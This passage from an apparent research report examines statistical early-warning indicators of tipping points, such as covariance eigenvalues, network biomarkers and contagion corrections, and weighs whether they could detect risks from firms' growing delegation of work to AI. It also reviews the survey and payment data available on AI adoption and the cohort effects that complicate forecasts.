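A related index comes from medicine. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting early-warning signals for sudden deterioration of complex diseases*, proposed a "dynamical network biomarker" for illnesses that worsen abruptly. It is a group of molecules that fluctuate more strongly as the patient nears the tipping point, become more correlated with one another and become less correlated with molecules outside the group. The index combines the three changes:

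I = SD × r_in / r_out

The index is SD × r_in / r_out, where SD is the average standard deviation within the group, r_in is the average absolute correlation within it, and r_out is the average absolute correlation between its members and the rest. If SD doubles from 1 to 2 while r_in rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and r_out falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the index rises from 1.25 to 8. The method needs only a few samples, and these can come from different animals or patients at the same stage of an illness, though the method then relies on ergodicity.

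### How the measures did in simulations

Chen, O'Dea and colleagues (2019), in *Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as early warning signals for critical transitions*, tested the largest eigenvalue on three simulated ecosystems: a harvested population, a lake receiving nutrients and a shallow lake with plants. Each had 400 coupled cells with differing conditions. As the pressure rose, they took 16,000 snapshots and computed the covariance matrix over a moving window of 1,000. In all three models, the largest eigenvalue grew near the tipping point and came to dominate the others. Its eigenvector also showed which part of the map was closest to tipping.

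The researchers then ran a model with no tipping point, in which rising pressure shifted each cell's usual state by a different amount. Spatial variance still rose (Kendall's τ above 0.74), which would have raised a false alarm. The largest eigenvalue stayed level because it is calculated from each cell's deviations from its own average over time. Spatial variance stopped rising once the researchers removed the trends from the data.

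The control did not test whether growing shocks common to all cells cause false alarms, because the random shocks in the simulations were independent from cell to cell and kept the same strength throughout. For their second indicator, Chen, O'Dea and colleagues divide the largest eigenvalue by the square root of the sum of all the squared eigenvalues, which gives higher figures than the share of total variance defined above. For the pair of coupled units, their ratio rises from 95% to 99.6%, while the share rises from 75% to 92%.

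The largest eigenvalue is also biased upwards when there are few dates. If N units are independent and have equal variance, a window of T dates gives a largest eigenvalue about (1 + √(N/T))² times the true one. For 400 cells, this factor is 2.7 with 1,000 snapshots and 5.8 with 200. For 200 firms and 24 monthly surveys it is 15, so the firms would seem to move together strongly even if they moved independently. Shrinkage, a statistical correction that pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one, reduced the error in the simulated ecosystem. The bias also changes with the number of firms that answer, so an analyst should compare windows of the same size.

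Weinans, Quax and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the performance of multivariate indicators of resilience loss*, compared 13 indicators on simulated networks of plants and pollinators. With 10,000 readings per species, all 13 rose before a collapse in a network of four species. The average correlation between species was a weak indicator in networks of 20. The average correlation and the largest eigenvalue's share of the total variance were among the three indicators that needed the most data, and neither had settled even after 10,000 readings. With 1,000 readings, the plain averages of the species' variances and autocorrelations did best. When the strength of the noise depended on each species' abundance, most indicators based on variance failed, but the largest eigenvalue's share still worked because it is a ratio.

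Yu, MacLaren and Masuda (2025), in *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals*, explain part of this weakness. With L independent readings, the estimated covariance of two units has a sampling variance of

(CᵢᵢCⱼⱼ + Cᵢⱼ²)/(L − 1)

where Cᵢᵢ and Cⱼⱼ are the units' variances and Cᵢⱼ is their covariance. For two units with equal variance and a correlation of 0.2, 100 readings give the covariance a relative error of 51%, against 14% for the variance of either unit. In a chain of four coupled units, Yu and colleagues scored each signal by how far its average moved between a safe setting and a risky one, relative to its error. In one case the variances of the two end units scored 7.77, and adding the covariance between them lowered the score to 6.84. In larger simulated networks, too, averages of covariances did worse than averages of variances.

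Some evidence does support using several series together. *Multivariate resilience indicators to anticipate vector-borne disease outbreaks*, a case study of West Nile virus, found that multi-series indicators lost less of their skill than single-series indicators when data were sparse. The best indicators in the study were based on variance.

### The same numbers from a common shock

Suppose now that two units have no influence on each other. On each date, the state of each is the sum of a common shock with variance Vc and its own noise with variance Ve. Their covariance is Vc and each has a variance of Vc + Ve, so the correlation between them is

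r = Vc/(Vc + Ve)

With Ve at 1, raising Vc from 1 to 5 increases the correlation from 0.5 to 0.83, the same change that slowing down produced in the coupled pair. The table compares the two cases, with σ set to 1 for the coupled pair and a new, unrelated shock on every date for the other case.

| | Slower recovery | Larger common shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the units | 0.5 to 0.83 | 0.5 to 0.83 |
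| Largest eigenvalue's share of variance | 75% to 92% | 75% to 92% |
| Largest eigenvalue | 1 to 5 | 3 to 11 |
| Variance of each unit | 0.67 to 2.73 | 2 to 6 |
| φ of the average of the two units | 0.61 to 0.90 | 0 to 0 |

The correlation and the share are identical, and both variances rise in either case. Only φ separates the two.

The network biomarker is less affected by a shock that hits every unit equally. Such a shock raises both r_in and r_out, so their effects cancel and the index rises only with SD, from 1.41 to 2.45 in this example. *SpatioTemporal Causal Network Diagnostics for Geographic Tipping Point Early Warning* applies the same three conditions to maps to limit false alarms from noise that neighbouring places share, and adds an estimate of local recovery. On sea-surface temperatures linked to the Atlantic overturning circulation, it scored 0.783, where 0.5 is no better than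 guessing.

### The Moran effect

Ecologists have studied common shocks since 1953, when Patrick Moran, the statistician behind Moran's I, tried to explain why lynx numbers rise and fall together across Canada. He suggested that shared weather could be enough. Suppose two separate populations follow the same rule,

x(t+1) = φ x(t) + e(t)

where e(t) is the effect of that year's weather and the weather in the two places has a correlation of r. Each population's variance is the variance of e divided by (1 − φ²), and their covariance is the covariance of the weather effects divided by the same amount. The factor cancels, so the populations also have a correlation of r, whatever φ is.

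Slowing down therefore does not raise synchrony in units that do not influence one another. If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.95 in both populations, the correlation stays the same. If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in only one of them, the correlation falls to 69% of r, because past weather still affects the slower population after its effects on the other have faded. Separate firms could likewise approach a tipping point while their synchrony stayed level or fell.

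Good field evidence requires populations that cannot mix, since migration also makes their numbers move together. Sheep on two islands of the St Kilda archipelago, off Scotland, cannot mix. Grenfell and colleagues showed in 1998 that the two flocks had risen and fallen in step for 40 years, and their model could reproduce this only if the islands' environments were highly correlated. Large-scale weather accounted for part of the correlation needed.

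Synchrony can also change because the weather does. Sheppard and colleagues reported in 2016 on the dates when 20 aphid species first fly each year across Britain. Over periods longer than four years, winter climate accounted for about 80% of the synchrony between places. That synchrony weakened after 1993 because winter climate itself became less synchronised. An analyst who had only the aphid dates might have mistaken this for a gain in resilience.

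### What happened before financial crashes

Economists face the same confusion when they study crises. Correlations between national stock markets jump after a crash, and many researchers had taken the jump as proof of contagion, meaning that the links between markets strengthen during a crisis. Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, a working paper that the Journal of Finance published in 2002, showed that correlations rise even if the links stay the same. Suppose returns in one market follow those in another,

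y = βx + e

where β is the strength of the link and e is the second market's own noise. If β is 1 and both x and e have a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.71. If a crisis makes the variance of x five times as large, the correlation rises to 0.91 although β has not changed. Forbes and Rigobon correct for this with

ρ = ρ* / √(1 + δ(1 − ρ*²))

where ρ* is the correlation during the crisis and δ is the relative increase in the variance of x, here 4. The formula turns 0.91 back into 0.71.

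When the Hong Kong market crashed in October 1997, its average correlation with 27 other markets rose from 0.20 before the crash to 0.53 in the month after it, and the usual test found contagion in 15 countries. With corrected correlations, the average rose only from 0.22 to 0.32, and the test found contagion only in Italy. The Mexican crisis of 1994 and the US crash of 1987 gave similar results.

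However, the corrected test could detect only large changes, because one month has few trading days. Belgium's corrected correlation was 0.37 in the crisis month, compared with 0.18 over the full period. Given the published errors, the difference needed to be about 0.5 to count as contagion.

The correction also assumes that the analyst can identify where the shock began. If an unseen common shock moves both markets, the correction removes only part of the bias. Forbes and Rigobon acknowledge this limit but expect it to matter little. In the table's examples it would matter a good deal. Applied to the correlation of 0.83, with one unit standing in for x, the formula gives 0.66 for larger common shocks and 0.60 for slower recovery. The true answer for the common shocks is 0.5, so an analyst would see a stronger link in both cases and could not tell larger common shocks from slower recovery.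 In *Contagion, spillover and interdependence*, Rigobon reviews later methods and warns that omitted causes, feedback between markets and changing variance combine to produce biases that vary over time.

Bua and Trecroci (2017), in *International Equity Markets Interdependence*, separated common shocks from country-specific ones and found that long spells of high volatility always coincided with economic slowdowns. This fits the idea that markets move together in bad times because a common cause affects them all.

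Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, looked for slowing down directly in daily values of the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, and of two other US and two European indices before the later crashes. After removing slow trends, they found that variance rose strongly before the Dow's four crashes, while φ showed a weak trend or none. Results for the other indices were broadly similar, though variance rose less clearly before some crashes.

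Stronger shocks raise the variance but not φ, so Guttal and colleagues concluded that the shocks had grown until they caused a crash while the market was still far from a tipping point. In a preliminary look at the 30 firms in the Dow before 2008, variance rose for most firms and correlation rose between most pairs, while φ showed no consistent pattern. Growing common shocks would produce this combination.

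Their trend removal leaves some doubt, since smoothing over a few weeks also removes any recovery that takes months. They report similar results with other smoothing settings. Some researchers still argue that markets do tip, for example in *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets*, a study of how links between markets change.

A rise in variance can be a useful warning even without a tipping point. Guttal and colleagues counted 16 episodes in 115 years of Dow data in which the variance rose almost without interruption. Five preceded the four big crashes and four preceded smaller crises, but the other seven were false alarms. The warnings came three months to five years ahead, so they gave little idea of when a crash would follow.

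### Firms that share an AI provider

Firms that delegate work to AI mostly depend on a few providers, whose decisions and faults reach thousands of customers at once. On 10 June 2025, a routine software update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from their network, and ChatGPT failed or slowed for much of the day. OpenAI also cut the price of o3, then its leading reasoning model, by 80% the same day. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, interrupted both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, so customers of rival AI companies can share a shock too.

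Such shocks matter more as firms delegate more. If a firm hands a share h of its work to a provider whose shocks have variance V, those shocks add h²V to the variance of the firm's output. Suppose h²V is 0.25 at first and the firm's own noise has a variance of 1. The correlation between two such firms using the same provider is then 0.2. If both double the share they delegate, h²V becomes 1 and the correlation rises to 0.5. Synchrony would therefore rise during any steady increase in delegation, with or without a tipping point.

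The network biomarker can give a false warning here, because a provider's shocks affect only one group of firms. Suppose every firm has its own noise and an economy-wide shock, each with a variance of 1, and one provider's customers begin to receive an extra common shock with a variance of 4. The customers fluctuate more, their correlation with one another rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and their correlation with other firms falls from 0.5 to 0.29. All three of the biomarker's conditions hold and its index grows fivefold, although every firm recovers as quickly as before.

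Greater dependence on one provider is dangerous in itself, because a single failure then does more damage. The remedy for that is a second supplier or a way to work by hand, whereas the remedy for a tipping point would be to slow delegation.

### Telling the two causes apart

Dates help distinguish shocks from slowing down when the shocks are few and public. Suppose a year of weekly data has a Vc of 1 in ordinary weeks. Four weeks with shocks about seven times as large would raise the year's average Vc to 5 and the correlation to 0.83. Leaving out those four weeks would bring the correlation back to 0.5, whereas slowing down would keep it high all year. This comparison requires weekly or daily data, because in a monthly panel June 2025 would contain both the OpenAI outage and the price cut, which push use in opposite directions.

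Another check is whether synchrony matches firms' exposure to a shared provider. Under common provider shocks, the covariance between two firms should be proportional to the product of their shares, hᵢhⱼ, and should be zero if either firm does not use the provider. If synchrony also rises among firms with no provider in common, there must be another cause, but it could be the economy as easily as a tipping point. Firms choose their providers, so customers of the same one may be alike in other ways, such as industry. Studying events in which a provider's actions or faults affect only some of its customers avoids part of this problem. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT but made no immediate change for software developers who reached its models through its programming interface. In August and early September 2025, faults at Anthropic degraded some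 of Claude's answers, and whether a customer received them depended partly on which servers handled the request.

Persistence is the most direct test, because φ of the shared movement rises when recovery slows and stays level when the shocks merely grow. An analyst can project the panel on the eigenvector and compute φ for the resulting series. This is one of the 13 indicators that Weinans and colleagues compared, and it held up fairly well with short records. The test fails if the shocks last. A new model or a lower price does not go away, so firms move to a new usual state and stay there. In a series of independent noise with a variance of 1, a single permanent jump of 2 in the middle of a long window raises φ from 0 to about 0.5. Outages give a cleaner test because they end, but they push firms towards doing the work themselves. A free trial pushes people in the opposite, more worrying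 direction, and its end would show how quickly they go back to doing and checking the work.

Placebo periods show how often an indicator rises when no transition is approaching. Guttal and colleagues compared trends before each crash with trends in years far from any crash, when strong rises in variance were extremely rare. AI use has no comparable decades without a transition. A substitute is to compute the same measures for work that the same firms do not give to AI, such as deliveries or building maintenance. If synchrony rises just as much there, the cause is probably in the wider economy.

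## What data exist on AI use across firms, regions and countries?

To distinguish slowing recovery from shocks caused by a shared provider, an analyst needs repeated records of how the same firms use AI. Statistical offices, AI companies and payment companies collect roughly this kind of data. Most of it measures adoption, and some measures intensity, or how much a unit uses AI. The data measure delegation only indirectly.

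### Who collects what

The most frequent official source is the U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every year the Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses, splits them into six groups and contacts one group every two weeks, so each business receives the questionnaire every 12 weeks (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). Since autumn 2023 the Bureau has asked each business whether it used AI in the previous two weeks.

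In the EU, national offices survey enterprises with at least 10 employees, and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, combines the results, most recently in *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in the European Union* (2026). The share of these enterprises using AI was 7.7% in 2021, 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025 (The Sofia Globe, *Eurostat*, 2025). Across the wider group of rich countries that have data, the share was 20.2% in 2025 (OECD, 2026).

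Some studies use data on the individual firms behind such averages. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* compares firms in 15 OECD countries and finds that larger firms, and those with more skilled staff and better digital systems, use AI and similar technologies more. *AI Adoption in America*, by McElheran, Li and colleagues, uses the 2018 Annual Business Survey of 850,000 US firms.

AI companies measure use from their own records. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use certain AI websites and apps, based on anonymised activity on its platforms. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the share at 17.8% worldwide, 31.3% in the United States and 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, which ranks first. Anthropic classifies samples of conversations with Claude by task and by how much of the work the user delegates. In September 2025, the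 *Anthropic Economic Index report* added figures for more than 150 countries and every US state. OpenAI's headline figure, 1.2 billion weekly users in Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), is a single world total, so analysts can't use it to compare countries, regions or firms.

Payment records measure AI adoption without relying on survey answers. Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, counts a firm as an adopter in any month when the firm pays for an AI product. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* uses a similar measure for small firms.

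| Source | Units | How often | First data | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | 1.2 million businesses a year | Every two weeks | Autumn 2023 | 24.6% use AI (September–October 2026) |
| Eurostat | EU countries | Yearly, except 2022 | 2021 | 20% of firms (2025) |
| OECD | Member countries with data | Yearly | Varies by country | 20.2% of firms (2025) |
| McElheran and colleagues | 850,000 US firms | One survey | 2018 | Under 6% of firms |
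| Microsoft | Countries and US counties | Half-yearly, then quarterly | First half of 2025 | 17.8% of working-age people (early 2026) |
| *Anthropic Economic Index report* and later editions | Over 150 countries, all US states | Every few months | September 2025 for places | Users work jointly with Claude in just over half of chats (January 2026) |
| Ramp | Over 85,000 US firms | Monthly | January 2023 | 56.8% pay for AI (October 2026) |
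| JPMorganChase | Small US firms, by starting year | Continuous payments | 2019 | 10% of firms from 2025 paid for AI within six months |

The same sources differ in what they leave out and in how much an outside researcher can see.

| Source | Measures | Leaves out | Open records for single units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | Adoption, plus occasional questions on tasks | Farms, railways, government | No, only tables |
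| Eurostat | Adoption | Firms with fewer than 10 employees | Countries yes, firms no |
| OECD | Adoption | Countries without a survey | Countries yes, firms no |
| McElheran and colleagues | Adoption of five technologies | Firms founded since | Approved researchers only |
| Microsoft | Adoption | AI built into other software | Countries yes, people no |
| *Anthropic Economic Index report* and later editions | Type of use | Users of every other AI system | Places yes, conversations no |
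| Ramp | Adoption and spending | Free tools, personal accounts, firms that are not customers | No, only averages |
| JPMorganChase | Adoption and spending | Free tools, AI built into other software | No |

### Where the series break

Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A shop that used a chatbot to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to "any business function". EIG, a US think tank, reports that the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, and that the first figure under the new wording was 17.3%.

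Some of that 7.3-point jump was real growth. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the rate grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, which is about 4 points, or a third of a point a month. At that pace, two months of growth would add 0.7 points and the new wording the other 6.6. Nobody can check this split directly, because the government shutdown stopped the survey for six weeks just before the change and the Bureau never ran the two questions side by side. If an analyst joined the old and new series, the jump would look like a tipping point.

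Under the new wording, the rate was still about 18% in April 2026. It reached 22% by the end of July and 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's chart of the Census data. Growth has sped up, but the evidence is only one year of data.

The other sources have breaks too. Ramp changed its method in June 2026, when its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced a shift of focus from adoption to spending per employee. Ramp still publishes year-over-year changes, so it has probably recalculated the older months. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduced a new classifier for conversations, a higher sampling rate and a new split between chats and traffic from software developers. Each of these changes improves the data but makes earlier editions harder to compare with later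 ones.

### One country, several adoption rates

The sources disagree widely even when there is no break in a series. In March 2026, Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) put US business adoption at 50.4%, compared with 18.9% in the government's figures. Ramp argues that surveys undercount adoption, and unclear questions probably do lower the reported rates. But Ramp's figure is based on its own customers, which are firms that chose a new corporate-card company, and there is no reason to assume they are typical. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) nevertheless presents Ramp's result as more than half of "all businesses".

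Measured adoption also depends on how firms are weighted. Allen found that about 18% of firms in the Census survey used AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals in a separate survey used generative AI for work. A third survey, of senior leaders at US firms, put adoption at 78% after weighting firms by employment. TechInformed reconciles the 18% and the 78% by noting that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but only 26.6% of employment. However, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) and its fuller version report that employment weights raise the Census survey's rate only from 18% to 32%. The remaining 46-point gap to 78% must come from differences in the questions or in who answers them.

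International figures have similar gaps. A survey of small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries, including France, Japan and the United States, found that 61% used at least one AI application, while the OECD's database shows 17% for small firms and 30% for medium-sized ones. Inc. Arabia's *OECD Report* notes that the survey reached its respondents through online platforms, so they were more digital than most firms.

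A constant bias does less harm to an early-warning indicator than one that changes. If Ramp's customers always adopt AI at twice the rate of other firms, the trend in Ramp's data is still informative. But if Ramp signs up more construction companies one year and more software companies the next, measured adoption can rise because the mix of customers changed, even if no firm started using AI.

### Patterns that come from the method

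Some of these datasets come from models that build in the spatial patterns an indicator is meant to detect. Microsoft's estimates for US counties are the clearest example. The *AI Diffusion US Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that combines each county's own data with its age mix, its degree of urbanisation and the estimates for its neighbours. The estimates for large counties depend mostly on their own data, while the estimate for Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 people, depends almost entirely on the other inputs. Moran's I would show that neighbouring counties are similar, but part of that similarity would come from the model.

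Microsoft's country figures understate spatial variance because countries with too little data receive the average of their region. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points this out, and several African countries have identical values. Suppose five countries in a region have measured rates of 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 15%, which gives a variance of 14.5. Adding five more countries at the regional average of 10% cuts the variance to 6.4. If Microsoft later gathers enough data to estimate those five separately, the variance will probably rise even if AI use has not changed.

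Growth alone also spreads units apart. Bulgaria's rate was 3.61% in 2023 (45% of the EU average) and 8.55% in 2025 (43%), but its distance from the average grew from 4.5 to 11.5 percentage points. If every country's rate stayed at the same percentage of the EU average, the variance across countries would grow about sixfold in two years. Baseline referencing would not remove this increase in variance.

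Regional figures from the Census survey are imprecise because the samples are small. Bonney and colleagues report a response rate of about 10% for the winter of 2025–26. At that rate, one two-week round brings in about 20,000 replies, or fewer than 400 for an average state. The sampling variance of a state's figure is then about 2.3 squared percentage points at 10% adoption and 4.8 at 25%. As adoption grows from 10% to 25%, sampling alone would therefore raise the variance across states by about 2.5 squared percentage points.

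The Bureau also withholds any figure whose standard error exceeds half its value. A small state with 70 replies would have its figure published only once adoption passed about 5%, so some small states would enter the data later than large ones. The state figures also exclude businesses with sites in more than one state, and these tend to be large. Among firms with at least 250 employees, adoption averaged 40.7% over the latest six surveys in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). The state figures therefore miss many of the firms most likely to use AI.

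### From adoption to intensity

Yes-or-no answers from firms have the same limit as a vegetation map that shows only presence or absence, because the variance across firms adds no information beyond the adoption rate. A firm that uses AI for one email a week gives the same answer as one that runs its customer service on AI.

Spending is a better guide to how much AI firms use, and it varies widely. In September 2026 the median firm paying for AI on Ramp spent $15.70 per employee a month on it, while the top 1% spent about $9,568, roughly 600 times as much. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that about 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. An average or variance of spending would therefore mostly describe a few hundred firms, though taking logarithms first would reduce the problem.

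Falling prices can hide growth in AI use when it is measured by spending. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October 2026, the volume of tokens (the units of text that AI models process and companies bill for) rose by 37.1% on Ramp, while spending rose by only 8.9%. Volume is the safer measure, but the data cover only customers who have connected their AI accounts to Ramp's token-tracking product, and Ramp warns that these customers do not represent all AI spending on its platform.

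### What comes closer to delegation

Measuring delegation requires knowing whether AI did a task and whether a person then redid or fully checked it. Several sources offer evidence on the first question.

Anthropic distinguishes "automation", in which the user hands Claude a task with little further involvement, from "augmentation", in which the user learns, refines the work or asks for feedback. *The Geography of AI*, a blog post about the September 2025 report, states that the most hands-off kind of automation rose from 27% to 39% of conversations in eight months. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software automated in 77% of cases, and consumers in about 50%. Anthropic (2026) reports that by January 2026 augmentation had risen back to just over half of consumer conversations. Either people became less willing to hand over tasks or the mix of users and products changed, and the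 totals don't show which.

Anthropic's September *Economic Index* report also found that, after adjusting for the kinds of task, people in low-use countries were more likely to delegate complete tasks to Claude, while those in high-use countries worked with it more collaboratively. A ranking of countries by adoption could therefore be close to the reverse of a ranking by delegation, which would complicate using leading countries as a preview of the rest.

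These measures cover only the conversation, not what users do with the output afterwards. A lawyer who asks for a complete contract and then spends an hour correcting it counts as automating, while a student who chats for an hour and submits the result unread counts as augmenting.

The Census Bureau asked firms whether AI had replaced tasks in a survey supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded. Among those using AI, 66% said that it only augmented the work people already do. At most 34% of them, or about 6% of all firms, replaced any tasks with AI, and 71% of the firms that did replaced only a small number. The Bureau ran an earlier supplement in the winter of 2023–24, so at most two rounds of data exist. Workers also use AI on their own initiative. Staff used it for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business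 function.

Ramp has tried to measure the autonomy of agents, AI systems that carry out work in many steps without a person directing each one. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasons that if agents worked around the clock, businesses would use AI almost as much on Sundays as on weekdays. But Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card payments. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use.

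The test is clever but weak. If 6.5% of the work started by people falls on Sundays, as with card payments, and one-seventh (14.3%) of the work of round-the-clock agents does, then agents did 42% of the work in late 2025 and none in 2026. Agents are unlikely to have vanished in a year when companies were releasing more of them, so the fall probably reflects something else, such as which firms joined the data. And an agent that answers customers' emails works mostly on weekdays, because that is when customers write, even if nobody checks its replies. Another proxy from Ramp is the share of cached tokens, which are text that a model rereads, as agents do during long tasks. This tracks agents more directly, but it doesn't measure whether people check the work either.

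None of these sources records the share of AI output that people review. The nearest hints come from surveys of how firms manage AI. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of its small-business programme, 86% used AI. Of those users, only 18% had fully integrated it into their core operations, and 74% had no formal policy on how employees should use it, though a firm without a policy may still check all its AI output. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) notes that these owners do not represent small businesses in general.

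The data also don't measure the ability to work without the tool. This may be the most useful thing to know, because losing that ability would make delegation hard to reverse. Outages could provide some evidence. Anthropic now samples its data by the hour, which could show how quickly people return to Claude after a failure. But checking whether a firm's work continued in the meantime would require sales or delivery records, which other companies hold.

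### How many units have ten readings?

Ten comparable readings per unit is a low bar, far below the 126 per window from the first section. Few units clear it.

| Units | Comparable readings by autumn 2026 | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| US firms in the Census survey | 3 on the new wording, for the sample that ended in July 2026 | Adoption |
| US states, sectors, firm-size classes and large metropolitan areas in the Census survey | 24 on the new wording, about 50 on the old | Adoption |
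| EU countries | 4 | Adoption |
| Countries in Microsoft's data | 3 by the May 2026 edition | Adoption |
| Firms on Ramp | Up to 46 monthly, not public | Adoption and spending |
| Firms in the Census supplement | 1 | Replaced tasks |

The first row is so low for three reasons. First, the Bureau replaces its whole sample every year, and U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* gives a maximum of five requests per business in that year. Second, because of the shutdown and the new wording, each firm in the sample that began in July 2025 was asked the old question only once and the new one three times. Third, few firms answer every time. If each firm had an independent one-in-ten chance of replying to each request, only about 1,200 would have answered the new question all three times. If the same firms always replied, about 120,000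 would have. Either number could support the design that uses separate units as replicates, which needs only two readings per unit, but the Bureau publishes no data on individual firms.

Among these official sources, only the Census survey's averages by state, sector, firm size and large metropolitan area are both openly available and long enough to give more than ten comparable readings. Ramp's published averages by sector, firm size and state add some more. All of these series measure adoption or spending, and no unit has ten readings of anything close to delegation.

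Records from before a unit used AI are scarcer still. Anthropic's data contain only people who already use Claude. Microsoft's activity data include people who do not use AI, but the company publishes only shares for whole places, so outsiders cannot follow a person from before their first use. Among the public sources, the Census survey came closest. At the beginning of 2024, 95% of its firms were not using AI to produce goods or services, but the Bureau dropped them from the sample after a year, so the survey does not show what they did afterward. Researchers with access to the Bureau's Business Register, from which the sample is drawn, could in principle link the answers to each firm's earlier size and payroll. That would give a baseline for the firm but not for its use of AI. The 2018 survey goes back further, but the five technologies it covered, such as machine vision and automated-guided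 vehicles, have little to do with chatbots.

JPMorganChase's payment records cover the longest period, going back to 2019, and include small firms that had never bought AI. Firms that started in 2019 took more than six years to reach 10% adoption, while those that started in 2025 took six months. The bank counts a firm as an adopter permanently after its first payment for AI, so this measure can't show a firm going back to working without it. Tests of recovery need the bank's count of current users, firms that pay in a given period, because that count can fall.

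## Do the leaders in delegating to AI show where others are heading?

In JPMorganChase's payment records, small firms that started in 2025 reached 10% adoption more than twelve times as fast as those that started in 2019, so the older firms would have been a poor guide to the younger ones. Space-for-time substitution works for AI only if later starters repeat what earlier starters did, but AI itself changes in the meantime.

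### Stage, date and starting date

Three things may affect how much work a firm delegates. One is its stage, meaning the time since it adopted AI. Another is the date, because every firm can buy better systems in 2026 than in 2024. The third is the starting date, because a firm's first systems and procedures may shape its habits for years. Demographers meet the same problem with age, period and birth cohort. The three are tied together:

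stage = date − starting date

No two firms can share a date and a starting date but differ in stage, so a larger survey doesn't help.

Suppose firm A began in January 2024 by delegating none of its tasks to AI and has added 10 percentage points a year, so it delegates 20% in January 2026. Firm B begins in January 2026 with far stronger systems and immediately delegates 15%. If all other firms follow the same pattern, each adds 10 points a year, and its opening share is 7.5 points higher for each year later it begins. At least three explanations then fit every firm's data equally well.

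| Assumption | Points per year of experience | Points per calendar year | Points per year of later starting | B in January 2028 if AI keeps improving | B in January 2028 if AI stopped improving in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The date has no effect | +10 | 0 | +7.5 | 35% | 35% |
| The starting date has no effect | +2.5 | +7.5 | 0 | 35% | 20% |
| Experience has no effect | 0 | +10 | −2.5 | 35% | 15% |

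Forecasting from a January 2026 snapshot would put B at 20% in January 2028, because A has two more years of experience than B and delegates 20%. In the table, that forecast is right only if the starting date has no effect and AI stops improving. If AI progress paused, B's delegation would keep rising as before under the explanation in the first row, but would stop rising under the one in the last row.

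*Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) gives the general rule that an analyst can add any amount to the slopes for stage and starting date, subtract the same amount from the slope for the date, and fit the data exactly as well. This ambiguity affects only the straight-line part of each effect. Bends can be separated without further assumptions, as *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains. If firms all speed up in the same month, regardless of when they started, the cause lies in the date. The cause lies in the stage if each firm speeds up in its third year, whatever the date, as would happen with a tipping point that firms reach through experience. Few firms have used the current kind of AI for three years, so there is little to compare yet.

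An analyst can estimate a range for the straight-line parts by stating some assumptions about them. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) does this by assuming that exclusion rises with age, falls over time and is lower for people born later. In the example of A and B, assuming that none of the three effects is negative limits the effect of experience to between 2.5 and 10 points a year. Under that assumption, B would delegate between 20% and 35% in 2028 if AI stopped improving. The range is wide, and the data on Claude users below cast doubt on the assumption that experience never reduces delegation.

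The three effects may also interact. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) argues that cohorts differ because the same event affects people differently at different ages. A powerful agent released in 2026 might change little at a firm that has spent two years building procedures around a chatbot, but determine the procedures of a firm that starts using AI that month. B's head start would then depend on what AI companies release next.

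### Do firms settle before the systems change?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The January 2026 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index report* cites about 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, both released the same autumn. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimates that this length doubles every 4.2 months when the required success rate is 80%. At that pace, a firm starting in January 2026 has systems that can handle tasks about 50 times as long as the systems of two years earlier could.

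In simulations by Clarke and colleagues, spatial indicators lost their predictive skill when a system took longer to respond than the pressure on it took to change. If the pressure to delegate changes over one doubling time, a firm that needs a year to reorganise its work has a response time about 3 times as long. For a person who changes habits within a month, the ratio is about 0.24. The comparison is crude because nobody knows how longer tasks translate into pressure to delegate, but it suggests that people may keep up where firms do not.

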